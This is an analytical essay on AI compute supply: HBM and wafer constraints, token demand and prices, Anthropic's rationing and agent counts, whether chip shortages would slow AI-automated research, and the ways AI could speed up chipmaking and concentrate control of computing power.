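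Dean's forecast of total computing power has been more accurate than his forecast of what would limit it. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. The actual number was somewhat over 15 million in January 2026, and another year of 2.6-fold growth would bring it to about 39 million. But he thought logic wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028, and by 2026 3 nm wafers were one of the two scarcest inputs.

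The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, starts from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis' figures imply HBM demand of about 4.3 billion GB in 2026. If memory makers met all of it, that year's production would be enough for 171 million agents at 25 GB each, or 33 million at 130 GB each. Epoch must therefore expect frontier agents to need far more memory than Kimi, which needs 4.5 GB for a long context. At 4.5 GB per agent, the same HBM would be enough for almost a billion agents, not counting the memory needed for model weights. This is consistent with Epoch's estimate of "billions" for efficient open models over a longer period.

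### Prices, quotas and the number of agents in use

In principle, the installed chips can already serve a great deal of demand. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimates that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI calculates that Blackwell GPUs alone could have handled that volume at the end of 2025 while running a model as large as Kimi, at least for short and medium contexts.

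The world's Blackwell GPUs might not meet demand if software engineers used AI heavily with long contexts. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as these employees, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the Blackwell GPUs could supply only 500 million a second.

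Epoch also estimates that demand grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. If supply were now twice demand and both rates continued, demand would catch up in about eight months. The demand estimate is based on total token counts, which include tokens from many small, cheap models, so demand for the largest models may be growing more slowly. People also use more tokens when the price falls.

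Prices suggest a shortage. Dylan Patel said in March 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier, even though Nvidia had since released much faster GPUs. Computers normally lose most of their value in that time. This may be partly because an H100 can now run better models, so its owner earns more from the same chip. But if newer GPUs were easy to get, few customers would pay more for an old one.

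Renting a gigawatt of computing power cost $10–13 billion a year in the spring of 2026. A gigawatt powers about 420,000 GPUs, and each GPU runs 14 long-context copies, so each copy costs 20 to 26 cents an hour. At 35 tokens a second, that is about $1.60 to $2 per million output tokens. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, which is plausible because the price also has to cover idle time and the processing of new input. A company that can pay a software engineer $50 or more an hour could pay much higher rents for computing power.

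Anthropic has also rationed access. It lowered its customers' usage limits at peak hours and offered them incentives to work at other times. These limits suggest that it had too few chips at the busiest hours, though not necessarily all day.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once. That is too few to include its customers' agents, so the figure presumably covers only the company's own work. If Anthropic's model were like Kimi, with 980 copies per rack, 30,000 agents would need about 31 racks, or 2,200 GPUs. Even if it needed ten times as much hardware, the agents would take 22,000 GPUs, equal to roughly 55,000 H100s. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025.

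Anthropic could therefore have run many more agents if it had used chips that were serving customers or training models. It probably either had better uses for those chips or could not find enough useful work for more agents. The number of agents in use is a poor measure of how many the hardware could run, because even a company that is short of chips can choose to run relatively few agents.

### Whether a chip shortage would slow AI research

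If AI systems could do most AI research, they might improve the next generation faster than people can. A chip shortage could hold this back, depending on how heavily the research relies on experiments that need chips.

Suppose a quarter of a research team's time goes into waiting for experiments, and AI makes the rest of the work k times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.25 + 0.75 / k).

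If AI researchers work ten times as fast (k = 10), research goes about three times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers could not make it more than four times as fast. Running more copies of them does not shorten the wait for experiments, because all the copies need the same chips. Dean expects the leading company to use 35% of its computing power for experiments by late 2027 and only 6% to run AI researchers, since more researchers would have too few experiments to run.

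People who expect software to overcome the shortage reply that the quarter is not fixed. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments, test ideas on smaller models and stop failures early. Efficiency gains also let the same chips run more experiments. Software has improved very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Dean estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, which would leave roughly a ninefold gain from better software, smaller models and lower profit margins. An older Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

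These gains came while AI companies were also buying far more chips for experiments, so we cannot tell from them how fast software would improve with a fixed supply. Some methods that work on small AI models also fail on large ones, and researchers can discover this only by running a large experiment. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The two were good substitutes in one of their models but not in the other, which accounted for how large frontier experiments had become. Data on four companies is not enough to determine which model is right.

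Even without a chip shortage, the need for coordination could limit how much additional AI systems speed up work. Epoch AI argues in a July 2026 report that millions of AI researchers would still have to divide up problems, coordinate and combine their results. A project whose steps depend on one another cannot go much faster with ten times as many workers. Faster copies would help more than additional ones, but running them would produce far fewer total tokens from the same chips.

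A chip shortage would therefore probably slow an acceleration in AI research but not prevent it. Efficiency gains are currently larger than the growth in computing power and need no new factories. AI researchers could use them first to get more out of existing chips. But large experiments would become a more serious obstacle as the rest of the work sped up. A forecast such as Dean's, in which AI research goes 50 times as fast by the third quarter of 2027, can only come true if the need for experiments falls very sharply, and nobody has demonstrated such a drop.

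### How AI could speed up chipmaking

AI could also help relieve the chip shortage. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research group Forethought distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI can improve AI software, design better chips, or help build more chips. Each loop produces more or better AI, which can then do more of the same work. The loops differ mainly in how long each round takes.

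A software improvement can run on existing chips within days or weeks, but a better chip design has to go through a fab first. On Rubin's schedule, a new chip would reach customers almost a year after tape-out, even if AI reduced the design work to nothing. AI could still shorten the years of work before tape-out and find errors that would otherwise require new masks and delay the chip by months.

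Dean expects AI's help to have only a small effect by 2027. Without it, he projects that the average AI chip made that year would perform 2.2 times as well as an H100 for its size. With it, he expects 2.4 times, or 9% more, mainly because companies would design more chips specifically for inference. He assumes that AI companies will use most of their AI researchers for software, where results come sooner.

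Increasing production takes longest when it requires new buildings and machines, because a fab takes three to five years to reach full output. AI could increase the output of existing fabs sooner. At the defect density used in earlier calculations, 47 of the 65 large dies on a wafer are usable. If AI helped engineers eliminate every defect, the same wafers would yield 38% more usable dies. AI could also help schedule machines, predict breakdowns or speed up EUV machines through software. All of these gains are limited, and much of the data that AI would need is secret or exists only in engineers' heads.

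To get past that ceiling, AI would have to speed up construction and the manufacture of mirrors, lasers and other machine parts. Robots could eventually do much of this work, but someone would first have to build the robots and the factories that make them. Forethought's third loop is therefore the most likely to take years per round. It could also go furthest in the end, because it removes the limit on the number of chips instead of only making better use of them.

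### Who would hold the copies

While chips are scarce, whoever controls the installed accelerators decides how many AI systems run and what they do. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

Companies often use AI chips that other companies own, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* counts ownership and use separately. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in that year. Google and Meta owned about a third, but their AI laboratories may have used less than half of that.

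Other users, such as cloud customers and the operators of older services, therefore had at least half of the world's AI computing power in 2025. But Dean forecasts that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta will use about 65% of the total at the end of 2027. AI laboratories that earn more from each chip can pay higher rents, and a long shortage would favour companies that had already signed long contracts or owned their data centres.

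Smaller companies would still be able to run open models. A rack that costs about $4 million can run about 980 long-context copies of Kimi K2.6, or one for every $4,000 spent on hardware. With closed models, only the developer and the cloud companies it chooses have the weights, so even a customer with plenty of its own accelerators cannot run a copy without the developer's permission.

Developers also have to divide their chips between customers and their own research. Dean expects the share of the leading company's computing power that serves customers to fall from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027, while the share for research, experiments and data generation rises from 25% to 63%. Customers would still get far more computing power, because he expects the company's total to grow 60-fold. But the most capable models might run mainly inside the company for months before anyone else can use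 them. Epoch AI expects prices for the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to soon match today's best systems.
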